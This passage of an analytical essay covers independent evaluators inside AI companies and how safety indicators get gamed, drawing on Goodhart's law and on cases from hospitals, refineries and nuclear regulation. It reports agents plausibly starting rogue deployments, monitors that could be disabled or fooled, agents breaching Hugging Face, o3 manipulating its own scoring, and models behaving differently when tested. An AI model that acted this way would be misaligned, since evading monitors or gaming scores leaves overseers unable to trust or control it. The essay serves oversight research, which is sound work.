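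$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.10 + 0.90} \approx 1.1\%$$

If it would have caught the model only 20% of the time, the same record lowers the probability to about 8.2%. (The 10%, 90% and 20% are invented.)

Testing named claims makes it hard for either side to be vague. Apollo has to say whether the evidence supports each claim, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess. But the list of claims also limits what the assessor examines. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, so its reports could support all four claims and still leave out a serious problem with, for example, the protection of model weights.

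### What METR found inside four companies

METR has already assessed several companies at once. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also received information that the companies had not made public, including accounts of incidents and details of how they used these models.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. According to the report, agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within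 months.

METR found that companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality, and an agent could disable or fool them. METR's best evidence came from a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that a current model would find the same attack very hard, because it does most of its planning in written reasoning that a monitor can read.

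A process indicator would have shown that Anthropic had monitoring in place, but it took an insider to find out that the monitoring could be switched off and why this was less alarming than it sounded.

METR's reassurance about active investigations applies only after a company starts investigating, and OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. How long a rogue deployment lasts may depend more on how long it goes unsuspected than on how well the agents resist after that.

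The report covered companies rather than single models at launch, and METR thinks it can repeat the exercise periodically. That would suit process indicators well, because readers could compare companies' monitoring using evidence the companies had not chosen to publish.

### Can six people check a company this large?

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity firm, thinks METR's six researchers can't check the figures inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. Employee-level access also gives the six researchers as many documents to read as an employee has, and Krell expects them to spend most of their capacity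 keeping up.

He is right about open-ended searches, but less right about checking figures. If each record takes two hours to verify, a sample of 59 takes 118 hours, or about half a week for a team of six. The team could check a different indicator every week and still have half its time for other work. The single researcher at Anthropic also shows that a very small team can find an important flaw if it knows where to look.

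When a small team finds no problems, that is much weaker evidence than when it finds one. If six people examine a tenth of the places where a serious problem could be and find nothing, there may well be one in the rest. Krell suggests treating the findings as those of a pilot and watching whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Others quoted alongside him were more enthusiastic, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard.

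### Depending on the company's goodwill

The companies choose their evaluators, and the law does not require them to keep giving them access. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to be lenient. Experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence.

METR's record is fairly reassuring about whether an evaluator can criticise a company without losing access. In May 2026 it reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and framing, and thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. A company that punished unfavourable reviews would hardly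 have done this, though one case can't prove that criticism is always safe.

METR's role has also changed a good deal. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement that described METR's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said METR had no formal arrangements or access commitments. METR now has at least one access commitment, from Anthropic, though it remains at Anthropic's discretion.

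Brundage and colleagues want rules that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. These include mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a company and its auditor. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

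The companies have some reason to worry that outsiders could leak their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep data on company computers, as both companies do, but not to control what evaluators may conclude from the data.

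### The September pledge

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, but the November agreements give them less. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the evaluators' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

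OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Training records and unreleased models are sensitive, and they are probably more useful than Slack for testing a claim about training incentives. But Apollo, unlike an employee, has to ask before it can follow up on something unexpected. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks highly of the chosen organisations, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned its obligations under a later White House agreement but not the September pledge.

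### What employees know

Employees often know which records are incomplete, and an assessor can't learn this from the logs alone. Suppose a company has 500 technical staff, and ten of them know that a team left several incidents out of the log. If an assessor interviews 20 staff at random, she has about a 34% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all ten.

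Staff can also come forward. If each of the ten independently has a 10% chance of approaching the assessor, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. But when an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If this lowers each person's chance of speaking up to 1%, the overall chance drops to about 10%.

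The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. That would help, especially at OpenAI if California is right that the company discouraged its staff from speaking up.

OpenAI's insistence on confirmation also has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. A better rule would let the assessor hear the employee's account in private, use it to look for supporting records, and base the published finding on those records.

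### From voluntary access to law

OpenAI says its agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, so a company would not be fined for picking an undemanding auditor or none, though it would be embarrassed.

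California's SB-53 doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. Two other Californian bills from 2025 focused on the auditors. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. An early version of SB 813 went further and proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Developers could then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

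Unlike the accord, that defence would give companies a strong reason to let auditors in. It would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to a careless developer. Certifiers and their sampling would need close supervision, since a certificate based on a sample from an incomplete list could protect a company from claims by the people it had harmed.

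## Why do measures stop working once they become targets?

A measure stops working as a target when people can raise it without doing more of what it stands for. An auditor can confirm that a developer's figures are accurate by matching test logs against computing bills, but even accurate figures can lose their meaning, because a company under pressure to report more tests may run more of them and learn less from each.

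Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For example, a government might notice that inflation follows the money supply and try to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Banks and borrowers then change their behaviour, and the old relationship breaks down. The best-known wording of Goodhart's idea, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

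The American psychologist Donald Campbell was probably the first to make this point, in versions dating back to 1969, and his claim goes further. He argued that heavy use of an indicator in decisions corrupts the indicator and also distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which are a decent guide to what pupils know under normal teaching. When the score becomes the goal of teaching, it becomes a poorer guide and pupils also get a worse education. By the same logic, a developer that focuses on improving a testing figure could end up with worse testing than it had before anyone tracked the figure.

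### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, anyone who picks the highest scores is partly picking the luckiest errors. Suppose an assessor scores developers' testing out of 100, true quality averages 50, and chance accounts for half of the variance in the scores. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of true quality for a developer that scores 80 is

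$$50 + \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 50) = 65$$

Nobody has cheated, but the score of 80 is 15 points too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone, and suggests that this form of the problem seems the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule can be used to correct the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both claims are right, because the correction gives a fair estimate of 65 but can't show which of two developers who scored 80 was lucky.

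*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure beyond the range in which it used to work. One example is the time staff take to resolve a monitoring alert. When nobody ranks companies on speed, those that take 30 minutes are probably better staffed than those that take six hours. If managers push the time down to two minutes, staff will start dismissing alerts without reading the logs, and faster times will mean worse monitoring.

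How much damage this does depends on how large the gaps between measure and goal can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of these gaps determines which form occurs, and that the law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are fairly common. Evaluation counts probably have a long tail. One script stuck in a loop can log 40,000 "tests" overnight, so the developer with the highest count may have had a fault like this rather than done more testing.

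*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure directly and so breaks its link with the goal. Careful managers tend to insist on both thorough testing and publishing the system card on launch day, so a punctual card is some evidence of thorough testing. A law that requires punctual cards will produce them without making any manager more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar possibility in training chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that predicts human ratings may learn to favour length, and a chatbot trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

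*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If a developer paid staff for every near miss they logged, staff might file many trivial reports, or even leave test environments badly configured so that near misses kept happening.

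In AI, the second party can also be the model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models it studied as too weak to manipulate their own scoring, but called it entirely plausible that later models would. By April 2025, METR had found OpenAI's o3 trying to manipulate its own scoring.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

Even a fairly good measure can do harm if it covers only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and a bonus for the one the employer can measure draws effort away from the others.

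A much simpler version shows the effect. A safety team divides $T$ hours between measured work, such as completing a standard set of tests, and unmeasured work, such as following up odd results. The team cares about the two kinds of work with weights $a$ and $b$, and outsiders add a reward $r$ for the measured kind. Assume also that an extra hour on either task is worth half as much once the team has spent twice as long on it. The hours left for unmeasured work are then

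$$u = T \cdot \frac{b}{a + b + r}$$

With 100 hours, equal weights of 1 and no reward, the team spends 50 hours following up odd results. A reward of 2 cuts that to 25. Such a reward pushes a developer to replace a few deep tests with many shallow ones.

A developer can avoid this loss by hiring more testers, although it can't find experienced ones quickly. A team with 200 hours would still spend 50 of them on unmeasured work. The two kinds of work may also help each other. If keeping a dated test log makes staff notice what they forgot to test, rewarding good logs could improve the testing.

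Measuring more things only helps to a limited extent. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, concludes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will prevent significant distortion.

### The best of 27

A developer can also improve a figure by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that its organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

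Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and their measured scores varied only by chance, with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a normal distribution, the best of them would on average score

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 27}] \approx \mu + 2\sigma$$

To find out how much chance matters on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models that were older or from other companies ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, $\sigma$ is about 11, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high.

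Meta's 27 versions presumably differed, so choosing the best one is sensible, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing. But when a version is chosen partly for its score, that score is too high on average, and leaderboard readers will take it for the score of a single entry. How much Meta gained is unclear, because the researchers couldn't see the private scores. Their simulations don't give a clear estimate either, since the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

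Companies that enter many versions also collect more of the users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited, so the higher win rate greatly overstated the model's overall improvement.

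The same selection would inflate the score on a safety test. Suppose a model truly refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and its developer tests it on 27 different random sets of 400 questions. The standard deviation between sets is 1.5 percentage points, so the best result will be around 93%. The developer could publish that result with complete records of that test, and an auditor who checked only the published test would find nothing wrong.

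### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) puts the number of injured at 180. Former US secretary of state James Baker chaired the panel, which BP funded, and it reviewed all five of BP's American refineries.

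Refineries distinguish personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. "Process" here means the industrial process. BP had emphasised personal safety and significantly improved it. The Baker panel found that the company mistook its falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was also acceptable, which gave it a "false sense of confidence".

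A site's overall accident rate can easily drop while its risk of a major accident rises, because minor accidents are so much more common. A refinery that cuts its falls from 50 a year to 25 will report a big improvement even if its chance of an explosion has doubled.

BP's mistake was to draw conclusions about the risk of a catastrophe from its injury rates, which measure a different kind of danger. The panel didn't accuse BP of manipulating those rates. The federal workplace safety agency seems to have been guided by injury rates too. CBS News reported the Chemical Safety Board's finding that the agency had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. The Board said that the agency's focus on sites with high injury rates had reduced its attention to rarer catastrophes.

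Some process indicators, such as the share of inspections completed on time, would have tracked the risk of an explosion better than the number of twisted ankles did. The panel found that BP's management system didn't ensure timely compliance with its own standards for equipment inspections, critical alarms and near-miss investigations. After the accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for better incident reporting and new safety indicators at BP. It is less clear whether such indicators would have prevented the explosion, since the panel's job did not include finding its cause.

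An AI developer would make the same mistake if it took a falling rate of offensive chatbot answers as evidence that it could contain its agents. Offensive answers are common enough to count every month, but a breach like the one at Hugging Face is rare and has different causes.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001 the English health service published a "star rating" for each of its organisations, based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers who did badly were publicly shamed and could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror". The reported improvements were large, but organisations also gamed the targets in many different ways.

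| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming that surveys and inspections found |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend less than four hours in the department | The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measured period, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | The worst services went from about 40% to nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" some response times to under 8 minutes |
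| Nobody waits over 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records |

(Three of the nine trusts had been adjusting their lists for about three years by 2001, so they must have started before the star ratings.)

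There is decent evidence that some of the gains were real. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that emergency departments had cut waiting times even though more people were using them, and that patient satisfaction had risen. Waits for planned admissions did not generally improve in the rest of the United Kingdom, which had no star ratings.

The best evidence comes from patients, because hospitals couldn't edit their answers. In surveys, 69% of patients in 2002/03 said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. By 2004/05 this had risen to 77%, but the official figure was 96%. The rise suggests that care did get faster, and the 19-point gap between the survey and official figures suggests that hospitals overstated how fast it was, although patients may also misremember their waits. Bevan and Hood conclude more cautiously that nobody knows how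 much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data.

Some of the worst harm fell on patients whom the targets didn't cover. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that figure is probably too low. This is an example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since new and follow-up patients competed for the same clinic hours.

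### Bonuses for low injury counts

Employers that pay bonuses for low injury counts encourage workers to under-report. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 gets 500 dollars if the crew has no recorded injuries in a quarter. A worker who sprains a wrist and reports it loses 500 dollars and costs his colleagues another 9,500. He can avoid this without falsifying anything by not reporting the sprain.

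Say a site has 20 injuries a year, 3 of them too serious to hide. Before the bonus, workers report 15 of the 17 minor ones, for a total of 18. Afterwards they report 6, for a total of 9. The employer will see the halved count as a success, although the work is just as dangerous. An observer might notice that reported minor injuries have dropped from five per serious injury to two, but this only suggests underreporting, since better handrails could produce the same pattern.

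It is hard to measure how often injuries go unreported, because there is no log entry to count. An AI developer that tied a team's bonus or launch date to a clean incident log would create the same incentive to underreport. An engineer can also dismiss an AI agent's strange action as a glitch more easily than a builder can hide a broken arm.

### Fraud, drift and honest reclassification

A figure can improve without any improvement in safety for quite different reasons. Suppose a developer launches ten releases in a year and fully tests six. Its coverage is 60%, but it could report 100% in any of these ways:

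| Type of change | What happens | Are the records true? | How an outsider could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone writes log entries for four tests that nobody ran | No | Computing records show no such tests |
| Drift | Staff gradually start to count a quick automated script as a full test | Yes, by a definition that nobody deliberately adopted | Comparing a sample of old logs with new ones |
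| Honest reclassification | The developer announces that minor updates, which include the four untested releases, no longer count, and recalculates last year's figure | Yes | Reading the announcement |

Fraud and drift both count as metric gaming because they lead readers to believe that the developer did more testing than it did. Honest reclassification doesn't count as gaming, as long as readers can still compare the new figure with the old ones.

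In the health service, mistakes seem to have been much more common than fraud. When auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Some of the improper waiting-list adjustments were apparently deliberate, while others came from junior staff who followed established but incorrect procedures.

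A regulator that treats every wrong figure as fraud will mostly accuse people who made mistakes, and they will learn to hide the next mistake. Drift is probably a bigger risk than fraud at AI companies, because developers replace their tests so often that the meaning of "tested" can change without anyone deciding to change it.

Honest reclassification can also do harm. Anthropic and other developers publicly rewrote their promises to pause, so they didn't deceive anyone, but the promises became weaker. Google's explanation that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release is harder to classify. It would be honest if Google had already decided that such releases don't need a model card on launch day, and self-serving if it came up with the rule afterwards.

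### What made gaming worse or milder

High stakes produced both the improvement and the cheating. The 8-minute ambulance target had existed since 1996, but some services were still missing it badly in 1999–2000. Performance jumped once the target counted towards the star ratings. For AI developers, most process indicators still carry low stakes, even under California's SB-53. The stakes are much higher for any result that can delay a launch, so gaming is most likely in tests of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

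Sharp cut-offs also made gaming worse. At ambulance services that had "corrected" their times, recorded times bunched just under 8 minutes. A developer with a 30-minute deadline for resolving alerts should expect a similar cluster at 29 minutes. Targets based on last year's performance cause a different problem, because they discourage people from exceeding the target by much. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise Soviet factory director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent", because the higher figure would become next year's target. A developer that reports unusually good coverage may likewise worry that regulators will make that level the minimum.

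Loose definitions made it easier for ambulance services to game their targets. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others. AI developers have even more freedom, since they mostly decide for themselves what counts as a release, a test or an incident.

The rated organisations also supplied much of the data, and the government wanted good results, so it didn't look hard for problems. Soviet supervisors sometimes even encouraged factories to game the plan, because the same indicators made the supervisors look good. AI developers also keep their own records, and a government that wants its companies to lead the world in AI has a reason not to examine those records closely. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI reduce this problem, but only for the questions they have agreed to study.

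Gaming was easier to detect where there was an independent source of information, such as a patient survey or an inspector on site. AI has a few such sources, including the organisations that AI agents break into. Inspectors could also examine each leading AI developer far more closely, because there are only a dozen or so, compared with about 600 rated health organisations in England.

Some organisations are also honest when it hurts them. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the programme itself. Anthropic did something similar when it searched its old test runs and disclosed the breaches it found. But Bevan and Hood warn that honest organisations can learn to game the measures once they see how honesty hurts them. Competition between AI developers and lawsuits like California's against OpenAI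 make this more likely.

Even if every employee is honest, an AI developer's pass rate can be misleading because the model may recognise the test and behave differently, a problem the hospitals didn't have.

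## Which designs make indicators harder to game?

An indicator is harder to game when its definition is public and fixed but the developer can't predict which of its records someone will check. It also helps to publish each figure next to another that would get worse if the developer gamed the first, and to make a false report hurt the developer more than it helps. No design prevents gaming entirely, and most also burden honest developers.

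### Hiding or varying the measure

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) recommends secrecy, randomisation, diversification and choosing the measure after the fact, among other remedies. Each can make an AI safety indicator harder to game, but each has drawbacks.

Exam questions are an obvious example of a secret measure. A regulator could similarly tell developers that it will assess how they monitor their agents, without revealing that it will measure response times on Sunday nights. A developer that wanted a good result would have to improve its monitoring in general. But Manheim warns that people gradually infer what evaluators measure, so a secret measure works best the first time it is used. If the regulator replaces it every year, nobody can tell whether monitoring has improved. A developer could also fairly complain that it had failed a standard it had never seen.

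Randomisation leaves the possible measures public but makes their weights uncertain. Bevan and Hood recommended more of it after studying the English hospital targets. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when it helps. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces the weights, the worker concentrates on the easier task.

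For example, a developer with 100 staff-hours might earn 1.1 points for each hour of cybersecurity testing and 1 point for each hour of biology testing, because its cybersecurity staff are better. If each area counts for half the score, the developer scores 55 by testing only for cyberattacks and about 52 by spending 48 hours on cybersecurity and 52 on biology. If the regulator instead commits to counting only one area, chosen by a coin toss, testing only for cyberattacks earns either 110 points or none, while the more even split earns 52 or 53 either way. A developer that dislikes risk will choose the more even split.

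The drawback is that a developer that does the same uneven work two years running may score 110 and then 0, which looks unfair and makes the scores useless for comparison. Ederer and colleagues also find that announced weights are better if risk doesn't bother the worker enough to change their behaviour. A hospital manager who could lose her job had good reason to avoid a bad draw, but a large AI company has much less reason if the worst outcome is a fine worth less than a day's revenue.

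Diversification means using several measures, such as coverage, testing hours and the results of repeated tests. It gives developers fair notice, but it makes more work for everyone, and Manheim warns that it achieves little if people can exploit all the measures in the same way. For example, if three figures come from the same test log, falsifying all of them is no harder than falsifying one.

Combining the figures into a single score can also hide important differences. Suppose developer A tests 9 of 10 major versions and 20 of 40 minor ones, while developer B tests 32 of 40 major versions and 4 of 10 minor ones. A tests a larger share of both major versions (90% against 80%) and minor ones (50% against 40%), but its combined coverage is lower (58% against 72%) because most of B's versions are major and most of A's are minor. Publishing the two figures separately avoids this problem.

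Finally, an assessor could collect ten indicators throughout the year and decide the following January which five count. The developer can't know in advance which ones to game, and the assessor can drop any figure that looks gamed. This is the least fair of the remedies, since the assessor could choose the five on which a favoured company did well. Feedback also comes late, and scores based on different indicators aren't comparable. Manheim suggests fixing the list in advance and letting an uninvolved third party choose from it. Drawing the five by lot, under rules set beforehand, would also remove the assessor's discretion.

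Most of these problems disappear if the regulator fixes the measure and randomises only the checks. American air pollution monitoring shows what can go wrong when checks are predictable. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particle pollution one day in six, on dates it publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared those days with the rest using 13 years of satellite data. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and over 7% lower when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. Sites that measured every day had no such gap.

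A developer that knows an assessor will visit in the first week of each quarter can likewise put its best staff on duty that week. Random dates would prevent this without changing what the indicator means. They are harder to organise, which is partly why the agency chose a fixed cycle.

### Publishing indicators in pairs

Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, recommended pairing indicators so that "both effect and counter-effect are measured" (quoted in Cummings 2016, *Balance Quantity Metrics with Quality Metrics*). In an example from his book, extracted in *Leadership Library*, a company measures its stock levels and cuts them until it runs short. If it also measures shortages, managers will notice when they have cut too far.

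The figures below are invented, but they show how pairing could work for AI safety.

| Indicator and its pair | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations run; expert hours per evaluation | 20; 30 hours | 200; 3 hours |
| Incidents logged; share that outsiders found first | 50; 20% | 20; 50% |
| Alerts closed within 30 minutes; share reopened later | 160; 2.5% | 196; 20% |

In the evaluation example, the developer divides the same 600 expert hours among ten times as many tests, so readers who see only the count would think testing had increased tenfold. Even if the developer also reported average hours per test, it could hide the change by recording hours in which a script ran and nobody watched, so only staff time should count. It could also run one test of 401 hours and 199 tests of one hour, which would leave the average at 3 hours but lower the median to one.

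Reporting the total number of incidents together with the share found by outsiders can separate better safety from worse logging. For example, if staff find 40 incidents and outsiders find 10, the outsiders' share is 20%. If staff then log only 10 of the incidents they find, the total falls to 20 and the outsiders' share rises to 50%. If the developer had instead cut its incidents by 60%, staff would find 16 and outsiders 4. The total would also be 20, but the outsiders' share would still be 20%. A developer could still lower the share by making its systems harder for outsiders to examine.

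In the alert example, staff who close alerts without reading them raise the monthly count of closed alerts from 160 to 196, but colleagues later reopen 40 instead of 4. Subtracting the reopened alerts leaves 156 properly closed in both months. Pairing the two counts works only if a team other than the one that closed the alerts decides which to reopen.

Pairing indicators takes little extra work and preserves comparability and fair notice. Its main weakness is that a developer may control both figures. The pair is much harder to game if someone else supplies one.

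### When does misreporting pay?

A developer that cares only about money will misreport when its gain $V$ is larger than the chance of detection $p$ times the penalty $K$:

$$V > pK$$

If a false report has a 10% chance of being detected, SB-53's maximum fine of $1 million gives it an expected cost of $100,000. Even the smallest company with the law's heavier duties earns that in under two hours. Better auditing alone wouldn't fix this, because if skipping tests lets the company launch early and earn an extra $10 million, it would still be $9 million ahead even if detection were certain.

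Fines aren't the only penalty, though. Say that exposure also costs the developer 5 million in lost business, brings a 20% chance of paying 50 million in damages, and brings a 10% chance of losing access to a market worth 200 million. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of misreporting is then

$$0.10 \times (1 + 5 + 0.20 \times 50 + 0.10 \times 200) = 3.6$$

The fine contributes only 0.1 million of this total. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would increase the total to 18 million, because that probability multiplies every term. If the chance of detection stayed at 10%, the fine would have to be 145 million to reach the same total.

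A false report can damage a developer's reputation without a court ruling, because customers and recruits can react on their own. But they have to care, and Anthropic kept its grade and first place in the Future of Life Institute's index after it weakened its promise to pause. Liability can cost a developer far more, but usually someone must suffer harm and connect it to the false report, which is difficult when the harms are rare.

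Losing market access may be the strongest deterrent because larger developers lose more from it. It is also the penalty a government is least likely to impose, particularly if its own agencies depend on the developer's models.

The chance of detection also determines whether random checks work. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) considers police who can patrol $G$ of a road's $Z$ miles. If drivers don't know where the police are, the expected fine for speeding on any mile is $KG/Z$, where $K$ is the fine if caught. When this is less than the benefit of speeding, $V$, drivers speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce their locations and at least slow traffic there.

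An assessor faces the same choice. Imagine a developer that should run 40 safety tests, saves 200,000 dollars for each one it fakes, and pays 1 million for each fake that the assessor finds. If the assessor repeats 4 tests at random, the expected penalty per fake is 100,000, and the developer fakes all 40. If the assessor names the 4 in advance, the developer runs those 4 properly. Random checks become the better choice once there are more than

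$$\frac{VZ}{K} = \frac{200{,}000 \times 40}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8$$

of them, at which point all 40 tests are worth running. A penalty above 2 million would achieve the same with 4 checks. The calculation is too pessimistic about developers that wouldn't fake a test at any price, and too optimistic about assessors, who may repeat a fake test without noticing anything wrong.

An assessor who can't make enough checks year-round could concentrate them in short periods. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that short periods of intense policing at random times can be part of the best strategy, and finds support for this in Belgian traffic data. With 16 checks a year, the assessor above could spread them over four quarters and deter nothing, or use all 16 in one quarter. If the developer knew the crackdown was under way, it would run all 40 of that quarter's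 tests. Choosing the quarter at random would stop the developer from planning its launches around the crackdown.

### Prompts and pass marks

A regulator can respond to a bad figure by asking questions or by imposing a penalty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly asks questions first. According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, each plant's operator reports its indicators every quarter, and the agency gives each one a colour from green to red. The agency set the boundary between green and white at the level that 95% of reactors had bettered, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. Under the NRC's table of responses, a single white indicator leads to a supplemental inspection. Further decline can lead to orders or the suspension of a licence.

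The agency now generally reserves fines for conduct such as wilful misreporting or discrimination against workers who raise safety concerns. This gives operators a good reason to report bad figures truthfully, because those lead to an inspection rather than a fine. The agency used to rely more on fines, but it often issued them long after the violation, and they were much smaller than the cost of repairs.

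An AI developer with coverage below 90% could be required to explain each untested release within 30 days and let an assessor examine two of them. A developer with 85% coverage would have little reason to lie under this rule, but a very strong reason if it needed 90% to sell its models.

Companies may ignore an indicator that has no consequences. Some English ambulance services missed their 8-minute response target badly for years until it counted towards their star ratings. An indicator meant to prompt questions therefore needs an automatic consequence, such as a deadline for the company's answer, which the regulator then publishes.

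But even the prospect of an inspection is enough to cause some gaming. One of the NRC's indicators counts unplanned reactor shutdowns. A paper attached to Spector (2000), *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*, warned that this indicator could discourage an operator from shutting a reactor down by hand when safety required it. The agency still uses the count. Similarly, an AI developer that logged every paused training run as a failure would discourage its staff from pausing runs.

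Companies also argue about what counts. *Archived FAQs* (2007), a record of questions about the nuclear indicators, is 170 pages long. In one entry, an energy company argues that a shutdown shouldn't count because the chain reaction was already dying out when staff tripped the reactor.

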